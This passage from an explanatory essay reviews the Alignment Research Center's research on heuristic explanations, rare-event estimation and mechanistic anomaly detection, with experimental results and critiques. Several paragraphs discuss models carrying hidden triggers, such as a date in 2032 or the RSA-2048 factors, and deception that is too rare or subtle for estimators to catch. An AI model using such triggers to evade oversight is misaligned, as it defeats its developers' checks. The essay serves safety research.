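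An ARC researcher answered that gradient descent involves the same kind of choice. Reducing the loss produces a useful mixture of memorised facts and facts derived from general rules, without anyone specifying which should be which. Optimising a suitable objective for explanations might therefore settle the same choices. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because reducing the loss would not lead an explainer to find deception that leaves performance unchanged. ARC's later plan to explain all the structure that training adds would remove the need to choose.

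A practical obstacle is that developers may continue training a model from years earlier instead of training each new one from scratch. If ARC's method was not running during the earlier training, the record it needs would be missing. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC accepts that this could be fatal to its plans and that it might have to ask the developer to start again.

### Using the reason to predict behaviour

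Judging whether a network has been explained well enough is hard. Matolcsi's companion post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes two tasks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose to make this concrete. Low probability estimation means estimating how often a rare event will occur. Mechanistic anomaly detection means detecting when a model has produced a good result for an unusual reason, such as by tampering with a camera. In its 2026 account of its agenda, ARC acknowledges that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, so the evidence so far is about estimation.

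Gross and colleagues studied a transformer that finds the largest of k numbers, and Wu's heuristic explanation of it is a favourable example. The Alignment Research Center says the explanation roughly follows the structure of one of the proofs but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them.

A calculation shows why this brings its estimates so much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds. Suppose that 1,000 incidental interactions each shift an output by 0.01 in one direction or the other. A proof that doesn't use the directions has to allow for a total shift of 10. If the directions are independent, the typical total is only about 0.3. The bound of 10 holds even if all the shifts line up, but the heuristic estimate is not useful in that case.

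Wu also trained a small recurrent network to increase a structural estimate of its accuracy. Gradient descent can't use the accuracy measured on a sample, because the network's answer to a given input stays the same until it suddenly switches as the weights change, so the gradient is almost always zero. Wu's estimator calculates the accuracy over the whole input distribution, which provides a usable gradient. This method often produced higher accuracy than training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for such tasks. Wu regards this as the first compelling experiment in which a deductive estimator beat traditional methods, but the network was tiny and its task was artificial.

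The results on language models are less encouraging. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes experiments that he and Wu ran on transformers with one, two and four layers and roughly a million parameters. They chose each token (word or word fragment) of the input independently at random. The rare event was that the model gave one particular token the highest probability of coming next. They picked target tokens for which this event had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measured the true values with about a billion runs of the model. Each estimation method was limited to the computation needed for about 100,000 runs.

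Their best structure-based method, quadratic logit decomposition, runs the model on random inputs and splits the last layer's values for each input into two parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. With 100,000 inputs, this gives ten billion combinations, but a sorting trick avoids checking each one.

They compared this to importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. An input that is 100 times more likely under the new distribution counts for a hundredth as much. One version raised the probabilities of tokens that seemed likely to cause the event. The other moved from input to input by replacing tokens, favoring replacements that made the event more likely.

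Both versions of importance sampling outperformed quadratic logit decomposition, which outperformed naive sampling. Matolcsi's post on the same subject, also called *Low probability estimation*, describes this as a negative result for ARC's methods. That is fair, since importance sampling does not explain why the event occurs. But quadratic logit decomposition uses only the last layer and starts from samples, so the experiment did not test an estimator that follows the computation through every layer. Hilton says ARC has not shown that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling on realistic transformers, because the estimator would need to find a lot of structure in a trained model.

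Hilton still expects structural methods to be necessary in the worst case. Suppose a model behaves normally until a prompt contains convincing evidence that the year is 2032. Testers might never write such a prompt, but someone who understood the model's internals could see that its behavior depended on the date. If the model relied on three separate clues, an estimator could multiply their probabilities to estimate how often all three appear together, without finding a prompt that contains them all.

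Matolcsi points out that whether probabilities can simply be multiplied depends on facts about the inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property holds for 2 prompts in 10,000. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. It may be impossible to tell from the model alone which case is closer to the truth. A circuit with uniformly random input bits avoids this problem because the bits are independent by construction.

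ARC responds that an estimate only has to reflect the information the model contains. If the weights represent a connection between untrue and unkind prompts, the explanation should include it. Matolcsi accepts that this might be enough to catch a model that is planning something, but doubts it would help predict accidental failures, since a model usually contains no information about how often it will fail.

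The Alignment Research Center also proposes learning about the inputs from samples while analysing the model mechanistically. It treats the two differently because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has shaped nature in that way. A simple example shows a benefit of this approach. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0, and the model fails whenever its input exceeds 3. The true failure rate is 0.135%. Estimating this rate by counting failures among 1,000 samples gives a typical error of 0.12 percentage points. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, and then calculating the failure rate from the bell curve, reduces the error to about 0.014 points. The gain depends on knowing the shape of the distribution, and nobody has a comparable formula for the prompts people write.

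Some triggers may be too rare for even a perfect estimate to help. Matolcsi repeats an example from Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A tester who guessed a factor at random would be right with probability about 2^−1,000. An accurate estimate of the risk would be so small that training the model to reduce it would have no noticeable effect. ARC acknowledges the problem and thinks it will need a more sophisticated method.

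### Which way the evidence runs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that if the no-coincidence conjecture about circuits is false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction. If, as ARC also thinks, reasons unrelated to explanations are more likely to make the conjecture true than false, a refutation should change our minds more than a proof.

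We can illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose we are 50% confident that trained networks have explanations of the kind ARC wants, and that the conjecture has a 95% chance of being true if they do and a 60% chance if they don't. Learning that the conjecture is true would raise our confidence only to 61%, while learning that it is false would reduce it to 11%.

The result depends heavily on the 95%, and there are reasons to choose a lower figure. The conjecture covers every reversible circuit with ARC's property, including circuits that no feasible search would find. A few strange circuits at each size could therefore refute it without affecting any network a developer might train. If we change the 95% to 70%, a proof raises our confidence to 54% and a refutation lowers it to 43%, so neither changes it much.

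Dunbar and Aaronson say a failure of the conjecture would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect to find them inside AI models. But the conjecture can fail even if such circuits are extremely rare. To draw conclusions about trained networks, we would also need to know whether training tends to produce inscrutable circuits. A refutation that supplied a fast method for generating these circuits would be much more worrying than one that only proved they exist.

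Results about estimation methods also transfer imperfectly to trained networks. ARC's method for random perceptrons relies on each neuron adding up many values, but a gate in ARC's reversible circuits reads only three bits. A method could therefore fail on deep random circuits and still work on wide networks. A method that succeeds on random networks, however, has not been tested on the structure that training adds.

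Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks provide a more direct test, because they contain learned structure and their inputs follow a known distribution. The ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* in 2026 accepts that ARC could not blame empirical regularities for a failure on purely computational systems. Matolcsi says it would be extremely impressive if one method explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that this would give some hope for realistic models. Explaining networks trained on only one task would be less persuasive. AlgZoo contains four families of tasks, and ARC has spent by far the most time on finding the second-largest number.

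Matolcsi reports that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, which they considered high enough to justify the work. Matolcsi puts the chance at about zero, but still thinks the attempt might produce useful techniques. Another ARC researcher believes that a framework for heuristic arguments that worked convincingly on neural networks would be valuable even if the larger plan failed.
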